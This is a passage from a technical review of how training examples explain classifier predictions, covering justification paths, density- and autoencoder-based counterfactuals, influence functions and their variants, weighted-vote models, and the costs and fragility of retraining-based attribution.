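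The argument rests on a proof for the rotated digits but only on experiments for ordinary image classifiers, and a random sample can easily miss small pockets. If one in 2,000 inputs of every class lay in a pocket, a test of 1,000 random pairs would miss all the pockets more than a third of the time. The researchers also checked predictions only at sample points along each path, so a thin strip of another class could cross a path unnoticed. Swaminathan and Akgün allowed colour values outside the normal range, so they could have found a path even if none exists among possible images. Fawzi and colleagues chose images by predicted class from the validation set, so they didn't check that a correctly classified *training* example lay at the end of each path.

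None of this restores much confidence in the criterion, because the search connected all 2,000 of the adversarial images and altered noise inputs, which were the most likely to lie in pockets. But the result doesn't extend to every neural network. Nguyen and colleagues' small examples show that wide networks with few input features can have separate regions, and the criterion can still reject something in those networks.

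### Requiring the path to pass through dense data

One fix is to accept a path only if it stays in regions with many training examples. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) use density this way to choose counterfactual explanations. They object to advice such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary, which may be impossible without first gaining new skills. They also argue that classifiers are less reliable where data are sparse.

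FACE treats the training examples as stops on a map and links those that are close together. The length of the link between examples xᵢ and xⱼ is

wᵢⱼ = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where p is the estimated density of the data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the ordinary distance. A link through sparse data therefore counts as longer. The user can also remove links that would require an impossible change, such as becoming younger. The algorithm then finds the shortest route from the test example to a training example that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough area.

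FACE's path starts at the refused applicant and has to cross the decision boundary, whereas a justifying path starts at the counterfactual and must not cross it. FACE also doesn't check whether the training example at the end of the path has the right recorded label. But Laugel and colleagues' definition could be extended to require that justifying paths avoid sparse data, as FACE does, which would rule out the detour through applicants with 50 years in one job.

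The new criterion depends on how density is estimated and how much density is required, so an auditor who could choose these settings could often determine the verdict. In FACE's experiments on artificial data, strict settings gave no counterfactual, looser ones gave a good one, and still looser ones gave a bad one. In one version of the method, linking each example to 4 neighbours at distances up to 0.35 gave the good result, while linking each to 10 neighbours at distances up to 0.80 gave the bad one.

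The formula also measures density only at the middle of each link. According to *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), practical applications of FACE either take this shortcut or use measures that avoid estimating density directly. The shortcut can miss an empty gap on either side of a well-populated midpoint. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) proposes a strict rule, under which every point on a link must be dense enough, and a looser rule based only on the link's average density. Only the strict rule would suit justification, since a link with a high average density can still cross a gap.

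Using only some of the training data can also create gaps. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran FACE on only a fraction of the training examples because a common implementation needed memory that grew with the square of their number. A path supported by the full data might be missing from such a sample.

Density may not solve the problem for images. An adversarial image is almost identical to a real photograph, so a smooth density estimate is nearly the same for both. The rest of the adversarial image's path might still fail the test, but Poyiadzi and colleagues didn't examine this. Their only image experiment turned two handwritten zeros into eights through a series of real training images.

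### Staying near the data in a learned representation

Another repair replaces the original features with a shorter description learned from the data. In the rotated-digit example, one number, the angle, describes every genuine image. Changing only the angle to turn a left-tilted 1 into a right-tilted 1 passes through the upright digits, which the network correctly classifies as red. No angle produces the adversarial image, so the path can no longer go through it.

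Real data don't come with such a description, so a second model has to learn one. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Their method, C-CHVAE, encodes the refused applicant's data, tries random codes at increasing distances from hers, decodes each one and runs the classifier on the result. It stops when the prediction changes. Features such as age stay fixed, and the search ends without a result if it leaves the range of codes found in the training data.

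They first tried C-CHVAE on artificial data in three clusters, where the class depended only on whether the second feature exceeded 6. Two older methods changed only that feature and moved many inputs to a corner where no data occur, while most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals landed in the clusters. On two sets of credit records, C-CHVAE also scored better than the older methods on closeness and connection to correctly classified examples, and on one set it led by up to 20 percentage points in avoiding outliers. But its suggestions tended to be harder to carry out, since at least one feature usually had to move further relative to other customers.

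The connection scores can't measure justification in Laugel and colleagues' sense. The classifiers in the credit experiments had straight boundaries, which leave no unjustified counterfactuals, so every method should have scored 100 per cent. But the scores differed between methods and changed with epsilon, most likely because the chains had to run through recorded customers rather than through any inputs the model assigned to the class. The results show that C-CHVAE stays closer to the data, which is useful, but not that it avoids pockets.

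C-CHVAE doesn't check for a path either. A repaired criterion could require a path between the codes of the counterfactual and a training example, with every decoded point in the same class. The counterfactual would also have to remain almost unchanged after encoding and decoding, or the path would justify a different input. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a related method by Dhurandhar and colleagues, which favors counterfactuals that an autoencoder can rebuild accurately. An autoencoder might well fail to rebuild the faint pattern that makes an image adversarial, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only tabular data.

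This criterion would need a good autoencoder as well as the classifier and its training data. If the autoencoder has learned little about a rare group of borrowers, it may reconstruct them poorly and make a sound counterfactual look unjustified. If its decoder generates plausible borrowers between two real groups, it may create a path that no past cases support. Laugel and colleagues introduced justification to guard against artifacts of the classifier, but this criterion would also be open to artifacts of the autoencoder.

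## Can an example be responsible without justifying, and the reverse?

Both can happen, even in classifiers small enough to check by hand, such as the three-nearest-neighbour rule that the bank's branch used. According to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), people traditionally regard nearest-neighbour classifiers as self-interpretable, because a few training examples determine each prediction. Retraining them with a changed label is also trivial, because training consists only of storing the examples.

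### Justifying examples that make no difference

Suppose eight training examples lie on a line at the points 1 to 8. Those at 1 to 4 have the label A, and those at 5 to 8 have the label B. The test example is at 4.6. Its three nearest neighbours are at 5, 4 and 6, and they vote two to one for B.

| Training examples | Label | Prediction at 4.6 if one of them is relabelled | Do they justify the original prediction? |
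|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | B, still by two votes to one | No |
| 4 | A | B, now by three votes to none | No |
| 5, 6 | B | A | Yes |
| 7, 8 | B | B, still by two votes to one | Yes |

The model predicts B everywhere above 4.5. All four B examples lie in this region and the model gets them all right, so all four justify the prediction at 4.6. But only the examples at 5 and 6 are responsible for it. Those at 7 and 8 are too far away to count in the vote, and relabelling both would not change it.

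Now suppose the example at 5 is mislabeled B and really belongs to class A. The model's prediction at 5 matches the wrong label, so the example still counts as correctly classified and still justifies the prediction at 4.6. Correcting the label moves the boundary from 4.5 to 5.5 and changes the prediction at 4.6 to A.

An auditor who distrusts the example at 5 might set it aside and ask for other justifying examples. She would get those at 6, 7 and 8, which all have correct labels, and might conclude that the prediction was well supported. She would have to relabel the example at 5 to learn that the prediction depends on it. She couldn't use relabelling to identify which example was mislabelled, however, since changing the correct label at 6 also reverses the prediction.

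### Responsible examples that justify nothing

For the reverse case, suppose five training examples lie at the points 1 to 5 and are labelled A, B, A, B, A in that order. The three nearest neighbours of an input at 3.1 are at 3, 4 and 2. Two of them are labelled B, so a majority vote predicts B. Relabelling either B example as A would change the prediction to A, so both are responsible for the original prediction.

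The two B examples are responsible for the prediction at 3.1, but no training example justifies it. The model predicts B only between 2.5 and 3.5, and the only training example in that interval is the A at 3, which the model gets wrong. It also gets both B examples wrong, because each has an A on either side. The pocket between 60 and 70 per cent in the branch's loan model had the same cause.

Relabelling the example at 3 leaves the prediction at 3.1 as B, but the model now predicts B everywhere, and the examples at 2, 3 and 4 all justify the prediction at 3.1. So relabelling an example can add justification for a prediction without changing the prediction.

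A prediction can lack justifying examples only in a pocket, and researchers haven't found any pockets in ordinary image classifiers. But in a large region, thousands of examples may justify a prediction even though few of them influence it much.

### Should the example belong to the predicted class?

A justifying example always belongs to the predicted class, but an influential example may not. Researchers who build explanations from training examples disagree about whether including an influential example from another class is a defect in the explanation.

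Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, consider explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar images in the training data were cats". They argue that the explanation looks logically broken if the most relevant training image is a dog. They expect people who see explanations like that to start ignoring even accurate predictions, and they cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make errors.

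They propose two minimum requirements. In the identical class test, the training example that a method ranks highest must have the class that the model predicted for the test example. The identical subclass test is stricter. They randomly merge the original classes into two new ones, so that cats and lorries might both belong to class A, and train a model on the merged classes. For a correctly classified cat, the highest-ranked training example must be another cat. A lorry fails the test even though it is also labelled A.

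They applied both tests to 14 measures of relevance, using six datasets of images, text and tables. They repeated each test ten times, with 500 test examples each time. They also compared each measure's rankings for a trained and an untrained model, because a measure that gives nearly the same ranking for both depends little on what the model learned. The table shows average success rates for eight of the measures. The gradients are of the loss on a single example.

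| Measure of relevance | Depends on the trained model? | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine between last hidden layers | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine between all hidden layers | Not reliably | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Yes | 0.226 | 0.180 |
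| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine between gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The influence function, which estimates the effect of removing an example, ranked an example of another class highest nearly two thirds of the time. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine between gradients, which measures whether two gradients point the same way, regardless of their length. Both tests have remained in use, for instance in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024).

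The recommended measure's near-perfect score on the identical class test says little, though, because its formula almost guarantees it. In a two-class logistic regression, an example's gradient is (p − y)x, and the sign of the error p − y depends only on the label. The cosine cancels the size of the error and keeps its sign, so the score for two inputs x and x′ is

cos(x, x′) if the labels match, and −cos(x, x′) if they differ

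If no feature can be negative, as with the brightness of pixels, cos(x, x′) can't be negative either. An example of the other class then can't get a positive score, so it can't outrank an example of the predicted class that has one. Hanawa and colleagues derive a similar formula for several classes and attribute the measure's success to the part that depends on the labels. The subclass test is more informative because the formula doesn't contain the subclasses. On that test, the label-dependent part alone did no better than chance.

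Passing the identical class test also requires much less than justifying a prediction. A training example can pass even if the model gets it wrong or no path connects it to the input. Both B examples in the row of five pass for the input at 3.1, and so does the mislabelled example at 5 in the row of eight.

### When the cause belongs to another class

In a nearest-neighbour vote, an example can only support its own class, but in a model that fits all its parameters to all the data, it can also support a prediction of another class. Images of dogs did this for the fish image in Koh and Liang's experiment. Suppose the bank's logistic regression on 600 loans refuses an applicant with a debt share of 70 per cent. By the influence formula, relabelling one repaid loan at 10 per cent as a default would raise her log-odds of repayment by about 0.012, about 30 per cent as much as relabelling a defaulted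 loan at 70 per cent as repaid. The repaid loan therefore helps to keep her refused, because it makes the model's slope steeper, which raises the predicted chance of repayment at low debt shares and lowers it at high ones.

A loan officer could reasonably decide not to show her this repaid loan, because "we refused you since this other customer repaid" sounds absurd without an explanation of the slopes. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't see why it counts as similar. But a method that leaves such loans out would misinform an engineer who wants to know what produced the refusal. The identical class test measures whether an explanation looks plausible, as Hanawa and colleagues say, so a method can fail it by correctly reporting what the model learned from.

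Training examples can also matter by opposing a prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that this happens when the model treats a training example as similar to the test example but their recorded labels differ. The A at 4 in the row of eight is one such example. Someone checking a doubtful prediction may learn more from it than from another B, because its opposing vote shows how close the decision was.

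### Why the same odd examples keep coming up

Influence functions fail the class tests mainly because a few training images have extremely long gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function and the dot product of gradients kept selecting these same images, whatever the class of the test image. A dot product multiplies the lengths of two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, so a very long gradient can produce a high score even if it points in a nearly unrelated direction.

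Examples with long gradients are usually ones the model fits badly, such as outliers and mislabelled examples. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, argue that such examples make poor explanations because they affect the whole model rather than the prediction being explained. They therefore set a small, fixed limit on how far reweighting a training example can move the model's parameters, and select the example that would change the prediction most within that limit.

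The answer follows from the formulas for influence. Changing the weight of example i by ε changes the loss on the test example by about Iᵢε, where Iᵢ is its influence, and moves the parameters by about ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖ε, where gᵢ is its gradient and H the Hessian. If the parameters may move at most δ, the largest allowed ε is δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. Every example has the same δ, so the ranking depends only on

relative influence = Iᵢ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

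An outlier has a large influence, but it also changes the model's parameters a lot, so dividing its influence by the size of that change removes much of its advantage. A variant of this method limits the expected change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

Barshan and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits. For 10,000 test images, the influence function selected only 2,704 different training images as the most helpful, and the model gave them an average probability of 0.17. Relative influence selected 8,582, with an average probability of 0.93. Results were similar for a neural network that classified small photographs.

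They also retrained the digit model without the highest-ranked image for each of 100 test images. Removing the image chosen by the influence function raised the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The parameters moved about ten times as far for the influence function as for relative influence. So relative influence found examples with nearly as much effect on the prediction and far less on everything else. (The gap between 0.0106 and 0.0084 is within the experiment's margin of error.)

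In another experiment, a network guessed the language of a surname from its letters and correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training examples were Russian names, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", that the network misclassified as Japanese. They are labeled Russian, so they would pass the identical class test, but they can't justify the prediction because the network gets them wrong. They resemble the two B examples in the row of five. Ranking by relative influence instead gave correctly classified Russian names ending in "kov", which look like support. Whether they justify the prediction in the strict sense depends on a path between surnames, which is hard to define.

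Barshan and colleagues are right that high-loss examples don't inspire confidence in the model, but that doesn't make them bad explanations. If a prediction depends on a mislabelled example, the person it affects should have less confidence in the model. They accept that an engineer may want such examples, and that the right choice depends on who receives the explanation.

Relative influence also loses an advantage in finding wrong labels. In logistic regression, the error factor |p − y| makes removal scores better suited to this task than relabelling scores. Dividing by ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖ cancels that factor, leaving the relabelling estimate divided by the length of H⁻¹x.

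### Sorting examples by influence and by label

Instead of choosing between plausible examples and influential ones, a method can show several kinds and say which is which. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, sort influential training examples into four groups:

| | Label matches the prediction | Label differs from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the prediction | Support | Support by contrast |
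| Works against the prediction | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

In the row of eight, the examples at 5 and 6 support the prediction and the one at 4 opposes it. The repaid loan at 10 per cent that helped keep an applicant refused is an example of support by contrast. The examples at 7 and 8 have no influence, so they belong to no group.

Nematov and colleagues prove that in a two-class model with the logistic loss, a training example that opposes one label for a test input must support the other. The ratio between the sizes of the two influences equals the odds that the model assigns to the labels. Strong opposition from an example may therefore mean that the other label has good support in the data, or that the model is confidently wrong.

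AIDE chooses which groups to show according to what the user wants. It shows both kinds of support for a prediction that seems right, support and opposition for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. Within each group, it selects examples that are influential, close to the test example and different from each other. This excludes irrelevant outliers but allows an outlier if the test example is an outlier of the same kind.

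Nematov and colleagues show that penalising every badly fitted example can keep relevant examples out of an explanation. They added French messages to a collection of English text messages, labelled 88 of them spam and 22 not spam, and trained a classifier. For a French test message, a good explanation should list French spam as support and the French exceptions as opposition. With AIDE, 99 per cent of the supporting examples and 90 per cent of the opposing ones met this standard. Plain influence functions did about as well, with 93 and 91 per cent, but RelatIF reached only 59 and 25 per cent. The exceptions broke the rule the model had learned, so the model fitted them badly and RelatIF ranked them lower.

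This result is good evidence against treating every high-loss example as noise. It is weaker evidence that AIDE finds the examples that cause a prediction, because the measure counts how many listed examples are French, and AIDE favours examples that resemble the test message. The researchers didn't relabel the listed messages and retrain to see whether the predictions changed.

The groups can also help diagnose an error. When an image classifier mistook a fish for a dog, the dog pictures that supported the prediction all contained people, and so did the fish pictures that opposed it. The fish pictures that supported it had no people. This suggested that the model was treating people as a sign of a dog, and the researchers found other pictures of fish with people that it had misclassified as dogs.

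### What people do with the examples

Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers, from professors to master's students, what they thought of AIDE's explanations. Among those who knew more about machine learning, 88 per cent agreed that the explanation of a wrong prediction helped them understand it, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. All of the volunteers said that contrasting examples improved their understanding. But the researchers didn't show them another method for comparison, which they say was to avoid biasing the answers. They also asked for opinions, and people may feel they understand a model better without being able to judge its predictions any better.

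Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, measured how well people judge whether a model's predictions are correct. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants were not expected to know, along with three training images of the class the model had predicted. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. One group saw the training images that the model represented most similarly to the test image, and the other saw images typical of the predicted class. The people who saw typical images judged 70 per cent of the predictions correctly, against 65 per cent in the other group, and decided about three seconds faster. They rated wrong predictions lower than the other group did, but rated correct ones about the same. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the system.

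The formula that ranked the typical images compares each candidate with an average image of its class and doesn't use the image being explained, so the examples it selects can hardly identify the cause of a particular prediction. They still helped people, presumably because a misclassified digit looks out of place beside three typical members of the wrong class. Both groups saw only images of the predicted class, so the study doesn't show whether examples of other classes would have helped more. *Comparables XAI* (2026) summarises a relevant earlier study in which typical examples improved understanding and trust, while counterfactual ones revealed the model's limits.

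### Newer tests

A test of responsibility should check whether the chosen examples affect the prediction, whatever their class. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses the brittleness test, in which researchers remove the training examples that a method ranks as most helpful, retrain the model and see whether the prediction becomes wrong. The study tried four methods on a small network trained on 500 examples. All four did better than random choice, even when their scores came from an untrained network. Similarity between inputs probably explains part of that success, since an untrained network has learned nothing from the labels.

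Other recent work still judges attribution methods by whether the examples they select look like support for the prediction. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the identical class test to language models by checking whether the top-ranked training text has the same label as the test text. When the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", a general-purpose measure of text similarity beat both attribution methods in the comparison. That result is unsurprising if the test favors resemblance, and it doesn't show that the similar texts had more effect on the model.

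Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, measure, without using labels, how well a weighted average of the chosen training examples' gradients reproduces the gradient of the test example. In three small language models, the ten most influential examples did much worse on average than ten random ones. Their squared error was more than 150 times the squared length of the test gradient, compared with less than twice for the random examples. Examples chosen for sharing words with the test text had an error below 1 per cent.

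Schoenegger and Roth suggest that influence and similarity diverge because a model can also reduce its loss on one text by training on a contrasting or otherwise dissimilar one. That fits the repaid loan that supported a refusal. But their measure is sensitive to gradient length, as the influence function was. The weights in its average must add up to 1, so the average can't scale long gradients down to fit a short one. Among the selections based on gradients, the *least* influential examples scored best, with an error about equal to the squared length of the test gradient, which is the error an average of zero would give. They may have scored well only because their gradients were short.

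In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would become about the test example without them. Examples get credit for resolving uncertainty rather than for having noisy labels. This may produce more sensible-looking lists than ordinary influence, but it doesn't show what would happen if the examples were relabelled, because a wrong label can make a model both confident and mistaken.

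### Models that predict by weighing training examples

The answers come closer together if the model itself predicts by comparing the test example with training examples. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, build such models by replacing the last step of an ordinary neural network. The network turns each input into a short list of numbers, h, and the probability of a class is its share of a weighted vote:

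P(class k) = Σ over examples labelled k of w(h, hᵢ) / Σ over all examples of w(h, hᵢ)

with w(h, hᵢ) = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²)

A training example has a weight of 1 if it is in exactly the same place as the test example, and the weight falls quickly as the distance between them grows. On eight of nine datasets, these models came within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks. On the ninth, their accuracy was 76.0 per cent, compared with 77.4 for ordinary networks. Each pass through the training data took about 50 per cent longer.

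As long as the network's representation stays fixed, this formula gives the exact effect of relabelling. If an example has 10 per cent of the total weight, relabelling it moves 10 percentage points of probability from one class to another. With two classes, relabelling supporting examples one by one, starting with the heaviest, also finds the smallest set of label changes that would reverse a prediction, as it did for the extremely wide networks. No example of another class can support the prediction, because all weights are positive.

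Applying the weights directly to the points on the line makes the responsible and justifying examples the same in the row of five, but not in the row of eight. In the row of five, the example at 3 now has a weight of 0.99 for the input at 3.1, and the B examples at 4 and 2 have weights of 0.45 and 0.30, so the prediction becomes A. The example at 3 is the only one whose relabelling would reverse this prediction and the only one that justifies it. In the row of eight, the examples at 5 and 6 are each still responsible for the prediction at 4.6, while those at 7 and 8 still justify it without affecting it.

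Weighted votes can also leave a prediction with no justifying example. Suppose the training set has one B at −1 and one at 1, and two A's at each of −1.4 and 1.4. At 0, the votes for B total 0.74 and the votes for A total 0.56, so the model predicts B. At −1 and 1, the nearby pairs of A's give A the larger total, so the model misclassifies both B's. No correctly classified B therefore supports the prediction at 0.

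A short list of neighbours usually explains these models' predictions well, but not always. Card and colleagues found that the single nearest training example had the class predicted by the full vote for 76 to 98 per cent of test examples, depending on the dataset. This check amounts to an identical class test. A vote among the ten nearest agreed with the full model for 77 to 99 per cent. Guaranteeing the outcome regardless of the other examples' labels usually required a substantial share of the training data.

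The total weight behind a prediction also shows whether any training examples are close to the input. The model correctly labelled an image of unusually wide-legged trousers, but even the nearest training images had low weights, which Card and colleagues take as a reason to be sceptical of the prediction. The path criterion would not detect this, because a justifying example can be any distance from the input.

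Card and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't explain why the network places two inputs close together. The network learned that placement from the labels, so retraining with one label changed would move the examples as well as change one vote. A training example with almost no weight in the final vote could still have shaped the representation that gave the other examples their weights.

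## What does each approach cost, and what must it assume?

The most direct test of whether an example is responsible for a prediction is to change its label and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of candidates. Searching for justifying examples requires no retraining, though it may take a million queries to the model. Faster estimates of influence rely on assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks, and for some networks even retraining gives a different answer each time.

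### Counting the work

Kabra and colleagues' definition of influence requires training two classifiers for each training example, one with each label. Their program took 22 seconds to train a classifier on 11,407 video frames, so training two per frame would take about 5.8 days. When they measured influence, they trained ten classifiers with each label to average out chance. Doing that for all 11,407 frames would take about 58 days, which helps explain why they sampled only 760 training frames for each behaviour.

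A bank that relabels existing loans can halve the time, because its ordinary model already gives the prediction under the original labels. It can also reuse the retrained models on any number of test examples, so explaining a thousand refusals takes hardly longer than explaining one.

FastBoot needs one training run, which takes 22 seconds. Comparing one frame with 1,000 others takes 2 seconds, so ranking all 11,407 training frames for one mistake takes about 23 seconds. At 22 seconds each, the 50 classifiers that BoostBoot uses would take about 18 minutes to train, and the 500 that the Bootstrap distance uses would take about three hours.

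The relabelling formula's computing time depends mainly on the number of parameters. With N training examples and p parameters, Yang, Xu and Yu say it is on the order of p³ + Np². Inverting the Hessian takes about p³ operations, and applying the formula takes about p² for each training example. On an Apple M1 Pro processor, their algorithm took 19 to 299 milliseconds on average to go through the training set for one test example.

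That speed depends on the models being small. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and inverting it would take about 10¹⁸ operations. Bae, Ng and colleagues explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that researchers avoid this by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient iteratively, without computing the full Hessian. The number of operations is then on the order of N times the number of parameters.

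Local Risk Assessment, the test that Laugel and colleagues use to find unjustified counterfactuals, involves no training. It samples n inputs in each layer around the test example, queries the model on all of them and compares them in pairs. In the worst case, it needs one layer for each correctly classified training example of the other class. With m such examples, the computation is on the order of mn².

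Suppose an auditor uses ten layers of 10,000 samples each, and repeats the test ten times to guard against a badly chosen epsilon. She then makes a million queries and up to five billion comparisons for a single applicant, and has to start again for the next one. Laugel and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because they propose the test as a diagnostic tool and don't expect users to generate explanations with it.

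| Method | Extra trainings | Work for each test example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining under each label | Two per training example, or one if the original model serves for the old labels | Score it with every retrained model | Training data, labels and training procedure |
| FastBoot | None, if the original training used its modified boosting | Compare votes with each training example | Training data, labels and the model's rules |
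| Relabelling formula | None | About p² operations per training example, once the program has inverted the Hessian | Training data, labels, loss and parameters |
| Local Risk Assessment | None | Up to mn queries and about mn² comparisons | Training data, labels and answers to queries |

### Access to the model and the data

The bank can use any of these methods on its own model, but an outside auditor may have fewer options. To retrain, she needs the bank's records, its algorithm and all the algorithm's settings. If she leaves out one step, such as filling in missing incomes, she will be explaining a different model. Local Risk Assessment only requires the bank to answer her queries and show her its records, so the bank can keep the model secret.

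Influence functions fall in between. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) describes them as post-hoc, since they work on a finished model and need only its gradients and Hessian. They therefore need more access to the model's internals than Local Risk Assessment does, but no more training.

All of these methods require the training data. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that users of post-hoc explanations can't always get this data, but conclude that it still seems necessary.

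An auditor with only part of the data can sometimes confirm a justification but can't rule one out. If a path connects the applicant to a correctly classified loan in the auditor's sample, that loan justifies the prediction, whatever the missing records contain. If she finds no path, a missing loan might still provide one. Partial data are less useful for retraining, because a model trained on half the records may not make the disputed prediction.

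### Retraining on random subsets

Training one model for each example is wasteful, because each retrained model provides information about only one label. Suppose the bank instead trains 500 models, each on a random half of its records. Each loan is then in about 250 of them. To estimate a loan's influence on the prediction for an applicant, the bank takes the average prediction of the models trained with that loan and subtracts the average of those trained without it. The same 500 models provide an estimate for every loan and every applicant. To study relabelling, the bank could keep all its records and flip a random few per cent of the labels in each run.

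*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts an estimator by Feldman and Zhang (2020) and the datamodels of Ilyas and others (2022) in this family. A datamodel is a function that predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples used to train it. The paper calls these methods effective but often impractical for modern networks, because they require training the model so many times.

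The number of models needed depends on how much their predictions differ. If the predicted probability for an applicant has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the bank's 500 models, the estimate of one loan's influence has a standard error of about 0.009, so an influence of 0.001 would be too small to detect. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes 2,000 models instead of 500. A larger collection of records doesn't by itself require more models, but single records usually have less influence in it, and smaller influences take more models to detect.

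Subset estimates also measure something slightly different from the effect of retraining with one change. In the earlier example of the small bank, neither of the two defaulted loans at 50 per cent had any influence, because either one was enough to sustain the refusal. A random half of the records will often contain only one of the two, and that one can then decide the outcome. Both loans therefore get a positive score, which helps an auditor who wants to find both.

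Researchers also retrain on subsets to check methods that need less computation. For each task, Bae, Lin and colleagues chose 100 random subsets and trained at least five models on each, which required at least 500 training runs. They added up a method's scores for the examples in each subset, then measured how closely the ranking of the totals matched the ranking of the actual results. This rank correlation is called the linear datamodeling score.

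### How influence functions fail in neural networks

The bank's logistic regression meets the assumptions behind the influence function because its loss is convex (shaped like a bowl) and training can reach the single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any of them.

Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining in networks of increasing size. They began with the iris flower data and a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when they trained it without. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because they used the exact Hessian, these errors came from the formula itself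 and not from a shortcut in computing it.

They then tested larger networks on two standard image collections, the MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss, picked the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. The table gives the rank correlations, with the networks listed roughly from shallow to deep.

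| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the estimates got worse as the networks got deeper. But weight decay didn't always help, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each figure also comes from only one test image. In the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image, so small differences in the table mean little.

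The hardest case was ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a network of 25.5 million parameters. Basu and colleagues chose two test images and, for each, retrained the network leaving out each of the 50 most influential training images in turn. The correlation between the estimated influences and the retraining results was below 0.15 for both test images. They suspected that this was due as much to the retraining results as to the estimates. To check, they trained the original network for the same extra time without removing anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Continued training alone could therefore outweigh the effect of removing a single image. They suggest measuring the influence of groups of images at this scale.

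Their way of retraining made this problem more likely because, to save time, they started from the trained parameters and ran only a small fraction of the original training. They report that retraining from scratch gave similar results, but a network that hasn't finished training will keep improving either way. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

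### What the estimates do measure

Bae, Ng and colleagues break the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can lead to a different low point from the one near the finished model.
- **Damping.** A network's Hessian often has no usable inverse, so programs add a small number λ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising any move away from the finished parameters.
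- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, retraining without an example also continues to fit all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the one removed.
- **Linear approximation.** The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- **Numerical error.** Programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

Bae, Ng and colleagues measured five sources of the gap between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining, in networks for images, tables and text. The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the gap. The linear approximation and the numerical error were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks. They conclude that influence functions give a good answer to a question other than how retraining would change the model.

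To state that question, let θˢ be the parameters of the finished network, whether or not training had converged. The new problem is to find the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here ε is again the extra weight on example z, so removing z means setting it to −1/N. Dᵢ measures how far the network's output for training example i has moved from the finished network's output. For the usual classification loss, using Dᵢ amounts to replacing each recorded label with the probabilities that the finished network predicts. When ε is zero, θˢ is the best solution by construction, because any other θ changes the outputs or the parameters. The slopes are therefore zero there, and the earlier derivation works without convergence. It gives

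shift ≈ −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ)

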